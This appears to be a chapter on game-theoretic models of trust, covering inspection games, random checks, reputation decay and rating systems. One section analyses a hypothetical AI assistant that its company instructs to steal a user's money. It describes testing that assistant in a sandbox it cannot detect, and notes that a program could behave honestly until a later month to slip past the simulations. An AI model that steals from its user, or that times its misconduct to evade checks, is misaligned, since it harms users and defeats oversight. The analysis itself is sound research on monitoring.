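### Cheap new names

On the internet, a cheat can often change names and stay in the same market. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, find that a great deal of cooperation is still possible in a community where members can do this, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members with established reputations.

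For the tempted seller with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, honest trade is worth 5. If customers trusted every new name immediately, she could cheat every month under a different one, which would be worth 10. In the endless game, a two-month boycott was enough to deter her and a one-month boycott was not, so the dues must last two months, during which customers refuse every new name. Honest beginners must wait too, because customers cannot tell them from returning cheats, and this reduces the value of a beginner's business from 5 to 4.05.

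Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one with dues, even though it would be fairer to trust newcomers until they do something wrong. They assume a large community in which members have limited lifetimes, meet at random and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because, without them, a community could trust all newcomers and threaten to stop after the first betrayal by anyone. Nobody would betray, so the community would never have to carry out the threat. With even a few mistakes, it would soon have to carry it out and treat newcomers badly.

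A fee for each new name could replace the waiting period. In the notation used here, Cabral's condition requires the fee to exceed θ/δ, or 0.56 for this seller, while two months without customers cost her 0.95. The fee also goes to someone, while nobody benefits from the sales lost during a waiting period. But a fee also keeps out honest people who cannot afford it or who expect to trade too little to recover it.

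Waiting periods have a further weakness if one person can hold several names at once. A seller who registers three names on the same day and trades under only one will have two more ready when she decides to cheat, and she will have lost nothing by waiting. To deter her, she must have to pay dues separately for each name, such as by filling a series of small orders at a loss.

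## Theory: checking at unpredictable times

A restaurant owner who orders extra-virgin olive oil every month may never find out that his supplier sends a cheaper blend. A laboratory can tell the two apart, but it charges for each test, so he tests only some deliveries. He learns nothing from the rest, whereas in most of the models so far the truster learned something from every completed deal.

The supplier and the owner have the payoffs of the running example, and the owner comes back every month. Assume that a test of that month's oil is always accurate, that the owner discovers the blend only by testing, and that he leaves for good after a failed test.

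### How many tests are enough

Let m be the chance that he tests a given delivery, and let V be the value to the supplier of honest trade for ever, (1 − θ)/(1 − δ). Sending the blend gains her θ today. With probability m it also costs her the rest of the relationship, which is worth δV today. She sends the real oil if

mδV ≥ θ.

With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, V is 5 and δV is 4.5, so testing one delivery in nine at random is just enough to deter cheating. At that rate, cheating every month until a test exposes her is also worth 5, so repeated cheating gains her nothing. If he tests every delivery, m is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ θ, as in the endless game.

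The required rate varies enormously with her circumstances:

| Cost of honouring | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 17% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| θ = 0.5 | 67% | 11% | 1% |
| θ = 0.8 | no rate is enough | 44% | 4% |

An owner who has settled on testing one delivery in nine is safe only while his supplier's prospects stay good. If her business falters and her δ drops to 0.6, she starts sending the blend, and he has no reason to test more often because he has seen no change.

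The same number of tests would protect him far less if she knew the dates. If he tests every ninth delivery, she sends real oil in the ninth month and the blend in the other eight, and every test comes back clean.

Known dates work better if a check also uncovers past conduct. Suppose he audits the supplier's invoices instead of testing the oil, and the invoices show every month she bought the cheaper blend. If the audits come every k months, her best time to start cheating is just after an audit, and she stays honest only if δᵏ ≥ θ. In the example, that requires an audit at least every six months. Random audits are still needed only once every nine months on average, so they cost him a third less.

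### When the supplier is about to leave

If the supplier knows which month is the last, she has no future orders to lose that month, so she cheats even if she is certain that the owner will test the oil. To deter her, the owner needs a penalty that doesn't depend on future orders, such as a deposit that she forfeits or a fine that a court will enforce.

If that penalty costs her F, she stays honest when m(δV + F) ≥ θ. In a twelve-month contract with a deposit worth 1, the price of one order, he has to test about 12 per cent of deliveries in the first month, 16 per cent in the sixth, 34 per cent in the eleventh and 50 per cent in the twelfth. Random checks should therefore become more frequent as the end approaches, but an owner who grows fond of his supplier would probably check less often. If the deposit is worth less than 0.5, even testing every delivery won't keep her honest in the last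 month.

If he checks *before* he pays instead, he can refuse the fake oil and deny her the gain. She gets 1 − θ by being honest and 1 − m on average by cheating, so checking at a rate of θ is enough even if they will never meet again.

### Why a successful inspector stops inspecting

So far we have assumed that the owner keeps to whatever testing rate he chose. But if his supplier is certain to send real oil, the owner pays for each test and learns nothing from it, so he would rather skip it.

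Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that the equilibrium is typically mixed. In the version used in *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017), a firm gains from an offence if the regulator is not inspecting and pays a penalty if it is. The regulator pays for each inspection and gains only from a conviction.

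Suppose a firm gains 1 if it offends undetected and loses 3 if it is caught, while an inspection costs the regulator 1 and a conviction is worth 10 to it. The firm would comply if the regulator always inspected, making the inspections wasteful, but would offend if the regulator never inspected, making an inspection worthwhile. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects 25 per cent of the time, which leaves the firm indifferent between complying and offending, and the firm offends 10 per cent of the time, which leaves the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

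When the penalty rises from 3 to 9 in this game, the regulator inspects less, 10 per cent of the time, and the firm offends as often as before. The rate of offending depends only on what an inspection costs and what a conviction is worth. Halving the cost of inspections would halve the number of offences.

A regulator that could commit to inspecting slightly more than 25 per cent of the time would deter the firm completely. Dilmé and Garrett prove that without this commitment deterrence is never complete, even when the regulator faces a long series of firms that see only its past convictions. If firms were certain not to offend for a while, the regulator could save the cost of inspecting by stopping a period early, and it would lose nothing because nobody would see that it had stopped.

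The restaurant owner could commit himself to testing by paying a laboratory in advance to pick the months at random. Fixed dates would also help him commit, because a supplier who expects a test in June will notice if none takes place. But random tests deter her better if he carries them out.

### A supplier who counts the tests

Limiting the number of inspections creates another opportunity to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises a classic game by Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the inspectee, who can count the inspections, commits at most one violation.

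The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose an undetected violation gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 and the inspector a payoff of -1, a detected violation reverses those payoffs, and no violation gives both zero. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one-third, and the inspectee violates in the first period with the same probability. If the inspectee complies in the first period and the inspector uses the inspection then, the inspectee can safely violate in the second. The overall probability of a violation is five-ninths.

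*Recursive Inspection Games* also covers Maschler's result that if the inspector can commit in advance to its odds of inspecting, the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain. In the small example, the chance of a violation falls to about one-third, and all violations come after the inspector has used its one visit. An inspectee who has behaved perfectly under inspection is then waiting for the budget to run out. Independent random draws, as in the olive oil example, avoid this because last month's test has no effect on the chance of another one now. However, they make the testing bill unpredictable, since some years will have many more tests than others.

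### After somebody gets caught

Catching one offender often makes others behave for a time. Dilmé and Garrett explain this "residual deterrence" by adding a cost of *starting* to inspect, such as hiring specialists or learning about an industry. Without that cost, past convictions don't affect later offending in their model.

A conviction reveals that the regulator was inspecting. Firms know the regulator would have to pay the start-up cost again if it stopped and later resumed, so they think it is probably still inspecting, and they offend less. Each period without another conviction makes them a little less sure. After a fixed number of such periods, offending returns to its old level and stays there until the next conviction.

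The start-up cost lengthens the quiet spell but raises the level to which offending returns. In the example above, with δ = 0.9, firms offend 10 per cent of the time if there is no start-up cost. A start-up cost of 2 raises this to about 15 per cent, and a cost of 5 raises it to 27 per cent. Dilmé and Garrett show that lower start-up costs reduce the long-run average of offences if inspections can be frequent enough. A long calm after a conviction is therefore a poor reason to relax, because it may come from a regulator that is slow to act.

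The paper compares the model with a police crackdown in Georgetown, which Sherman documented in 1990. Arrests and fines rose sharply over six months and crime fell modestly. Residents still thought offenders ran a higher risk at least a month after the crackdown ended. That lasting belief is consistent with the model, in which firms cannot see whether inspections continue, although one episode can't rule out other reasons for it.

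Each firm in the model acts only once, whereas a supplier who trades every month could stop cheating after a rival is exposed and resume when vigilance has faded. The regulator also gains directly from convictions, while most trusters would rather not be betrayed. When the inspector cares only about deterrence, Dilmé and Garrett find similar cycles, but also equilibria in which it never inspects.

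### Concentrating checks on a few

Spreading random checks evenly can waste them. Suppose a supermarket has 90 oil suppliers like the one above and money for five tests a month. If it picks five of the 90 at random, each supplier faces a one-in-eighteen chance of being tested, half of what is needed to deter cheating, so they all cheat. If it announces that it will test only 45 of them, each of those faces a one-in-nine chance and sends real oil. The supermarket can then stop buying from the rest.

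Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, develop this idea for policing. In their example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, all 50 would-be offenders commit crimes. If they check only those with brown eyes, and check all of them, only the 25 would-be offenders with blue eyes do.

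Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of checking, whatever the mix of temptations in the population. Concentrating checks on one group helps when a modest increase in checking deters few people and a larger one deters many. If each extra bit of checking deters fewer people than the last, it is best to spread checks evenly. When concentration is best, the police should use any increase in their budget to enlarge the closely watched group and keep the intensity of checking the same. In the example, one more check lowers the crime rate from 25 to 24.5 per cent.

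People must know which group they are in and be unable to change groups. Eye colour meets the second condition better than a supplier's name does, because a supplier on the unchecked list could sell her blend through a firm on the other list, where the tests at least have a chance of finding it.

Between 2000 and 2003, police in Eastern Flanders, Belgium, concentrated speed checks on particular stretches of motorway. They announced in advance which stretch they would watch during a six-hour period, but hid the radar and did not say exactly when it would operate. Eeckhout and colleagues studied records covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets, and estimated that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would be close to its cost.

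Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies similar reasoning to school exams. If learning takes pupils a lot of effort, a test that might cover anything gives them too little reason to study any one topic, so teachers should announce exactly what it will cover. Similarly, a truster should find out whether random checks across all dealings would reach the required rate. If not, it is better to protect a few important dealings reliably than to protect all of them too weakly.

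### When a calendar is better than a lottery

A truster may also check because he needs the information. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether its backup generator works, even if inspections have no effect on the maintenance firm. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator with both motives and a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. The best policy that keeps the firm working hard is to review at regular intervals if information matters most, and to inspect at random if incentives matter most. The random inspections have the same chance of happening at every moment, however long ago the last one was.

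In the 2018 version of their paper, the regulator can carry out the best policy by keeping two lists, one of recently inspected firms and one of the others, and choosing firms to inspect at random from the second. Each firm therefore gets a respite after an inspection. This would be a mistake with olive oil, because testing one delivery reveals nothing about earlier ones, so the supplier could cheat safely throughout the respite. A respite makes more sense when later inspections can detect earlier neglect, such as skipped maintenance.

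The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and colleagues, 2023) considers an employee on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. To prevent secret shirking, the employer should inspect periodically if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as in a search for a new drug, and randomly if it mainly delays breakdowns, as in running a power station. This is because the employee's own conduct changes how willing he is to gamble on when he will be punished. Most betrayals of trust seem closer to the power station, because honouring trust usually means preventing something bad.

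Regular dates can be enough if the trusted party has to report its own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent whose compliance can lapse through bad luck or lack of effort, and whose lapses persist until the agent fixes them. The principal achieves the greatest possible compliance by inspecting on a fixed cycle and suspending inspections while the agent admits to a problem. This depends on lapses lasting long enough for an inspector to find them, so a supplier who can switch back to real oil the day before a visit has no reason to report a lapse.

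### Trust as checking less often

People often describe trusting someone as no longer feeling a need to check on them. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models this as a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The player watches a partner closely until the partner has cooperated enough, then checks only occasionally. This shortcut saves time and attention, and it does best when the relationship lasts for many rounds and the stakes are neither trivial nor very large.

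*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. Its trusting player begins with tit-for-tat and checks each of the partner's moves, which lowers its own payoff. After three cooperative rounds, it cooperates every time and checks each round with a probability of 25 per cent. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. An exploiter cooperates for those three rounds and then always defects. These two compete with players who always cooperate, always defect or always use tit-for-tat, in a population of 100 where players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

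When checking a partner's move reduces a player's payoff, tit-for-tat becomes rarer because it has to check in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting players are the most common type when this reduction is intermediate, and including trusting players and exploiters in the population increases cooperation at every size of reduction that Perret and colleagues tested. The effect is small in games where players mainly need to coordinate, because unconditional cooperators do well there without checking anyone.

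Checking less also makes a relationship more forgiving. A single accidental defection ends mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, but a trusting player misses most accidents. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust adds most to cooperation when players make mistakes in 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. Reducing the checks from 25 to 4 per cent helps in the milder games but lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strongest.

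A rough calculation shows why the exploiters do badly. Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, with mutual cooperation worth 1 a round and successful exploitation 1.5. After the three rounds of close watching, an exploiter succeeds for four rounds on average and earns 6, and then both players defect and earn nothing. Honest play would have earned 47 over those remaining 47 rounds. Exploitation would earn more than honest play only if the trusting player checked fewer than about one round in fifty. Almost all the protection comes from the continuing checks, since anyone can behave well for the first three rounds.

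So the result offers only limited reassurance about deception. The exploiter follows a crude plan, and Perret and colleagues fix the threshold and the rate of checking instead of letting them evolve. They suggest that cleverer deceivers might push trusting players towards longer trials and more frequent checks. The players also don't know when the game will end, so a patient deceiver cannot save a betrayal for the final round, when it would gain most.

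In the olive oil example, a cleverer deceiver could use a clean record to profit from reduced testing. Suppose the owner tests one delivery in nine for two years, finds nothing wrong and cuts the rate to one in twenty. The supplier now does best by sending the blend every month until a test exposes her, which is worth 6.9 to her instead of 5. She gains the extra 1.9 because her honesty during those two years led him to test less. If she expects the cut, she has even more reason to be honest beforehand, because she would lose more by being caught. In the month before the cut, a testing rate of 8 per cent would be enough to keep her honest. A spotless record is a good reason to stop testing for information, but the owner still needs to test often enough to deter a tempted supplier.

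An employer who can design the monitoring may safely let it become less frequent. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, finds that an employer who wants lasting effort should use a system that occasionally produces bad news, and should dismiss the employee immediately when it does. Over time, the bad news should become less frequent but more precise. The employee also becomes more entrenched, so incentives need not weaken. An owner who simply tests less often does not make his tests more precise.

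### Simulating the other player

All these checks cover what somebody has already done. If the trusted party is a computer program, a truster may be able to run a copy and see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a truster who can do this for a fee.

In their example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, she and Bobble each earn $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. They deal only once, so without simulation she keeps her money in the bank. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. The assistant either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

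There is now an equilibrium with trade. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble sends a thieving assistant 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Alice's simulation rate equals θ, the rate found earlier for checks before payment, because an honest deal gives Bobble only a sixth of what it could steal.

If the programmer charged less, Alice would not simulate Bobble more often, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and Bobble does not pay the fee. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750. Alice has the same problem as the inspector. If she could commit to simulating slightly more than five times in six at the original fee, Bobble would never cheat and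 she would gain about $19,200. The equilibrium without trade also remains possible.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation allows outcomes that are better for both players in a broad class of trust games. It can also harm both, for instance if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

A program that makes random choices is harder to predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), Alice can pay to simulate Bob's robot, but she learns only the probability that it will cooperate. If it cooperates, she and Bob each earn $20,000. If it steals, Bob takes $100,000 from her. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates with a probability of at least 100/120, or about 83 per cent, so Bob has no reason to build a more reliable one. But at that rate she only breaks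 even on the deal and can't recover the simulation fee. She therefore doesn't simulate, and trade collapses.

The remedy is to give Alice a way to trust Bob partially. Suppose she has a safer arrangement in which an honest robot earns each of them $10,000 and a thief takes only $25,000, and the robot cannot tell which arrangement she has chosen. Bob now has to offer a robot that cooperates at least 88 per cent of the time, or she will choose the safer arrangement after simulating. If simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which he sends such a robot 92 per cent of the time and otherwise sends one that always steals. Alice simulates about three times in ten and otherwise uses the safer arrangement without simulating. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200. The smaller stake limits what a thief can take and makes simulation worth paying for.

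Both models let Alice examine everything the program might do in the game. In a long relationship, a program could be honest for twelve months and steal in the thirteenth. A simulation of any earlier month would show only honest behavior, as would that month's record, so Alice would discover the plan only if she simulated month 13.

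## Theory: letting trust decay

A seller who has filled a thousand orders can cheat fifty customers and still show an average rating of 95 per cent. Designers of rating systems use trust decay to stop a long good record from hiding new betrayals. Trust decay is any rule that makes past good behaviour count for less as time passes. People use the term for at least three rules, which protect trusters against different threats.

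### Three rules that share a name

Under *forgetting*, old evidence loses weight as new evidence arrives. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, add up a trader's good reports, G, and bad reports, B, and give her a score of

(G + 1)/(G + B + 2).

A newcomer starts with a trust score of 0.5, and seven good reports and one bad one raise it to 0.8. To let old reports fade, the system multiplies its totals of good and bad reports by a forgetting factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, before adding each new report. If λ is 0.9, a report counts for about a third as much as a new one after ten more have arrived. If λ is 1, nothing fades, and if it is 0, only the latest report counts.

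In one example, a trader gets 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, her score falls back to 0.5 only after the last bad report. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after the seventh.

The examples below use a simpler version, with a single score S that can reach 1:

new S = λS + (1 − λ)x,

where x is 1 after an honest act and 0 after a betrayal.

Both formulas count reports and ignore dates, so a seller who stops trading keeps her score indefinitely. *Idle drift* lowers the score while nothing happens. For each month without a sale,

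new S = ρS,

where ρ (rho) is slightly below 1. With ρ = 0.98, a full score falls below 0.8 after twelve idle months. This does nothing to restrain a seller who trades every week. It helps against a thief who takes over an abandoned account, and against the seller described earlier who keeps spare names in reserve.

*Asymmetric updating* makes trust fall faster after a betrayal than it rises after honesty:

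new S = S + u(1 − S) after an honest act,
new S = S − wS after a betrayal, with w greater than u.

Forgetting is the special case in which u and w both equal 1 − λ.

### How many betrayals a good record covers

Suppose customers buy from anyone with a score of 0.8 or more, and a seller has just completed 100 honest sales. If her score is a plain average, it is still 100/125 = 0.8 after 25 betrayals, so she can cheat 26 customers before trade stops. With λ = 0.9, her score falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so she can cheat three. If a betrayal moves the score three times as far as an honest act, with u = 0.1 and w = 0.3, the first betrayal takes it to 0.7 and she can cheat only one.

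The advantage grows with the length of the record. After 1,000 honest sales, she can cheat 251 customers under the plain average, but still only three and one, respectively, under the other two rules.

These counts assume that each customer learns of all earlier betrayals before paying. If forty people send money before the first of them complains, she cheats all forty whatever λ is.

They also treat every sale alike. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. As one remedy, Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each report by the value of the transaction. A seller who ships a hundred $10 orders and then takes $1,000 for another without shipping it averages 99 per cent by number of sales but only 50 per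 cent by value.

### Fading evidence also forgives

A rule that gives less weight to old honesty also gives less weight to old betrayals. An oscillating attacker, who alternates between earning trust and exploiting it, can take advantage of this if she still gets good reports while her score is low, perhaps from customers who place small orders without checking it. For example, she could cheat whenever her score is at least 0.8 and be honest otherwise.

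| Rule | Betrayals after 100 honest sales | Honest sales needed to return to 0.8 | Long-run share of betrayals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26 | 4 | 20% |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 23% |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Asymmetric, u = 0.1, w = 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 11% |

Forgetting shortens each burst of betrayal but doesn't reduce the long-run share of betrayals. Near a score of 0.8, a betrayal lowers the score by 0.8 × (1 − λ) and an honest act raises it by 0.2 × (1 − λ), so she needs four honest acts to make up for one betrayal, whatever the value of λ. Fast forgetting even increases the share, because each act changes the score more, which lets her average score fall further below 0.8.

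Asymmetric updating reduces the share, because she now needs more honest acts to make up for each betrayal. Once she has settled into a cycle, she needs eight per betrayal with the steps in the table, and would need twelve if the steps were very small.

If nobody will deal with her below 0.8, she can't rebuild her score once it falls below that line, and forgetting becomes much more effective. A plain average still lets her cheat about one customer in five. With λ = 0.9 she can cheat one in seven, and with λ = 0.5 or the asymmetric rule she can't cheat anyone without losing her business. So how a platform treats low-scoring sellers may matter more than its forgetting factor.

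This attacker's score is also a poor predictor of her next sale. She cheats everyone who waits for it to reach 0.8, but delivers the goods to those who buy at 0.75.

Asymmetric updating penalizes honest sellers who sometimes have bad luck. Suppose one honest sale in twenty goes wrong and looks like a betrayal. Under the asymmetric rule, a single accident puts even a full score below 0.8 for the next four sales, so an honest seller is below 0.8 at least 18 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.9 and equal steps, one accident lowers a full score only to 0.9.

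### When old evidence really is worth less

If decay lets cheats regain trust and doesn't reduce the share of betrayals, it needs another justification. The usual one is that a business may have changed hands, so its recent sales are better evidence than its old ones.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, work out when it is right to discount old evidence. If a seller's chance of honouring a deal never changes, discounting is a mistake because it throws away good evidence. In their example, a party succeeds five times and then fails once. The full record gives a score of 0.75, while a decay factor of λ = 0.5 gives about 0.5.

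Decay also limits how certain a truster can ever be. With λ = 0.9 in Jøsang and Ismail's formula, all the reports on a seller together never weigh more than ten new ones, so with an endless perfect record their score approaches about 0.92. If λ is two-thirds or less, no seller can reach 0.8.

ElSalamouny and colleagues represent changing behaviour with a hidden Markov model, in which a party moves at random between states that an observer can't see. Their main example has four states, in which the party acts honestly always, 70 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of the time or never. In each period the party either stays in its state or moves to one of the other three. They calculate how far the score is, on average, from the true chance that the next act will be honest.

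If the party is more likely to change its behaviour than to keep it, the best score gives all past behaviour equal weight. Recent evidence doesn't help in this case, because the party has usually changed again by the time the observer has it. If the party usually keeps its behaviour, some decay gives better estimates. But when changes are very rare, the error becomes extremely sensitive to λ, and if they never happen, weighting the full record equally is best again. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that decay makes sense only when changes are fairly infrequent, and that choosing λ well remains difficult.

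Hidden replacement, as in Phelan's model, gives a more exact answer for idle sellers. With the same 2 per cent chance of a change each way, the reputation of a seller from whom nobody buys changes each period from μ to

0.98μ + 0.02(1 − μ) = 0.5 + 0.96(μ − 0.5).

When a seller stops trading, the gap between her reputation and 0.5 shrinks by 4 per cent each period. A reputation of 0.98 falls below 0.8 after twelve periods, so a customer who needs to be 80 per cent sure should no longer buy from her. In this case, the drift follows directly from Bayes' rule.

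While a seller is idle, their reputation should drift towards the long-run share of honest sellers. If honest sellers have a 3 per cent chance of turning tempted each period and tempted ones have a 1 per cent chance of turning honest, that share is 0.25, and a good reputation falls past 0.8 after seven periods. A reputation that starts below the long-run share should improve while the seller is idle. Drift towards complete distrust would be correct only if honest sellers eventually turned tempted and never changed back.

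Some evidence suggests that allowing for change helps in practice. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, adjusted Yelp restaurant ratings for changes in quality, differences between reviewers and the influence of earlier reviews. The adjusted ratings were much more informative than the plain average. Because they made these corrections together, the improvement can't be credited to the allowance for change alone. A restaurant's quality can also decline without any betrayal of trust.

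All these calculations assume that behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the score. An oscillating attacker violates that assumption because she changes her behaviour when her score reaches 0.8. The rule that best estimates a restaurant's drifting quality can therefore also produce the score she uses to time her cheating.

### How far back ratings should count

A simple way to forget is to show only the latest ratings. If customers buy only from sellers with no betrayal in the last N months, each betrayal leads to an N-month boycott. For a seller with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, extending the window from two months to ten raises the loss from a betrayal from 0.86 to 2.9. At δ = 0.5, the loss rises only from 0.38 to just under the 0.5 she would gain by cheating, so even the longer window doesn't deter her.

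If customers look at an average instead, a longer window also lets her commit more betrayals in a row. At a cutoff of 0.8, she can betray customers in a fifth of the sales in the window, which allows four betrayals in a row if the window is 20 sales and 20 in a row if it is 100.

Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, study mechanisms that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past transactions. They look for the window length that makes truthful selling worthwhile under the widest range of conditions. Longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less truthful, possibly because an occasional lie barely lowers an average of many good ratings. No single window suits every seller, so a platform would need to know something about its sellers before choosing one.

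Dellarocas (2003) analyses a rating mechanism like eBay's, which publishes the totals of good and bad ratings from the N most recent periods. Buyers can't see how hard a seller tries, and even one who tries hard sometimes delivers something worthless. He finds that publishing ratings from more periods doesn't make the market more efficient. A longer window prolongs the penalty for accidents as well as for cheating.

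A platform could also keep the full record private and publish only a grade. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, defines a rating system as a set of possible announcements and a rule for choosing among them based on everything the platform has seen. If everyone knows the seller is an ordinary profit-maximiser, hiding information this way can't improve on the payoffs the players could reach if the full record were public.

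The result changes if buyers think the seller might be a commitment type. Ekmekci shows that a system with a finite number of grades can then keep a patient seller's expected payoff close to her commitment payoff after every history. Cripps and colleagues found that a false reputation fades when buyers see all the noisy evidence. Coarse grades prevent this by keeping buyers from becoming sure of the seller's type. Ekmekci also constructs systems that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

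### Riding a reputation bubble

The cycles mentioned earlier, from *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), arise because records are short. Each customer sees only what the seller did in the last K periods. The seller may be honest or tempted.

Once a tempted seller has K clean periods behind her, another honest sale can't improve her record, so she has little reason to delay cheating. After she cheats, customers can see the betrayal, but they still trust her a little more each period because they know she wants it to drop off the record. Economists call this rise in trust a reputation bubble. A customer who sees the betrayal near the end of the record knows her type, and also that she will probably wait for the record to clear before she cheats again. The loss falls on a later customer, who sees a clean record and can't tell her from an honest seller.

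Suppose, as a simplification, that half of all sellers are honest, and that a tempted seller ships while a past betrayal is visible and cheats as soon as it disappears. If the record covers K periods, she cheats once every K + 1 periods. When K is 5, she cheats one customer in six, and a seller with a clean record is honest with probability 86 per cent. When K is 11, she cheats one in twelve, and that probability rises to 92 per cent. Longer records help customers here, but they also make a reformed seller wait longer for a clean one.

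Liu and Skrzypacz also put a lower bound on the seller's payoff at every moment of the game, not only at the start.

Customers in this model know how old each betrayal is, unlike those in Pei's *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, who can't tell a betrayal that is about to drop off the record from one committed last month. In Pei's model, trust therefore can't recover as a betrayal ages, so the seller gains nothing by exploiting a reputation and rebuilding it. With a longer memory, more customers hear about each betrayal, but each has a less precise idea of what the seller did in any particular period.

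Pei's conditions don't hold in the trust game, so hiding the dates might restrain a craftsman who enjoys serving loyal customers but fail against a seller who can steal more when more people pay her.

### A reputation that is just good enough

In *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time*, Mell (2015) doubts that one-time customers will study a seller's record. In his model, a community remembers m of the seller's past acts. Each new customer hears about one of these acts, chosen at random, and expects her to do the same to him, while she calculates carefully. Her latest act then replaces a random one in the memory.

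Mell finds that the seller's behaviour depends on her patience and on whether cheating becomes more tempting as more people trust her. If it does, a very impatient seller never builds a reputation, and a sufficiently patient one may always be honest. A seller between these extremes is honest when the number of her good acts that the community remembers is below a cutoff and cheats when it is above, so in the long run her reputation moves back and forth across the cutoff.

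For example, suppose she gets 1 by cheating a customer who trusts her and 0.5 by serving him honestly. If he doesn't trust her, she gets 0, or loses 0.1 if she had prepared to serve him honestly. With δ = 0.9, Mell's formulas give the following results.

| Acts remembered | Good acts remembered, in the long run | Share of her acts that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or 7 | 64% |
| 20 | 8 or 9 | 43% |
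| 50 | 5 or 6 | 12% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

With a memory of ten acts, she is always honest only if she is extremely patient (δ above 0.98). At δ = 0.9 she settles for a middling reputation, and about a third of customers hear something bad about her and stay away.

A longer memory makes her behave much worse, the opposite of the result in Liu and Skrzypacz's model. One more good act raises the chance that the next customer trusts her by ten percentage points when the community remembers ten acts, but by only two points when it remembers fifty. The community remembers the good act for longer, but most of that benefit comes too late to matter much to her.

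The models give different results because their customers use records differently. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, one visible betrayal reveals the seller's type, so a longer record exposes her for longer. In Mell's model, a betrayal is one anecdote among many, and a longer record dilutes it. To tell whether a longer memory would help, a platform would therefore need to know whether its customers react to any bad report or to roughly the average report.

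If cheating becomes *less* tempting as trust grows, middling reputations don't last. A moderately patient seller who starts above a certain level of reputation builds a perfect one and protects it, while one who starts below that level uses up her reputation. Mell suggests that giving newcomers the benefit of the doubt may then be worthwhile, since it can start them above that level.

He also considers a public relations specialist who makes sure customers hear about a good act whenever the community remembers one. A single good act is then enough to win everyone's trust, so the seller never behaves honestly while the community remembers two or more good acts. Some impatient sellers behave better than before, because a good reputation is now easier to earn, but patient ones behave worse. The advantages of a short memory disappear if the seller can choose what people remember.

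### Marks that never fade

The opposite policy is to remember all bad behaviour permanently and ignore good behaviour. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) studies a system in which trusters know only how many recorded betrayals, or black marks, each trusted party has. The paper compares this system to the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that publishes the number of complaints against each firm but not how many customers the firm served.

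All trusted parties in the model have the same character, but the temptation to betray varies from one encounter to the next, and only the person facing it knows how strong it is. If the deal is honoured, each side gets 1. If it is betrayed, the truster loses 1 and the trusted party gets 1 + x, where x is the strength of the temptation. After each encounter, the trusted party survives to the next with a fixed probability. Once she has so many marks that nobody will trust her, she leaves and a newcomer with a clean record takes her place.

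Aperjis and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium where trusters don't randomise, people with more black marks are less likely to betray. Everyone in the model has the same character, so a mark isn't evidence of a worse one. But each mark brings a person closer to losing everything, so they betray again only when the temptation is stronger.

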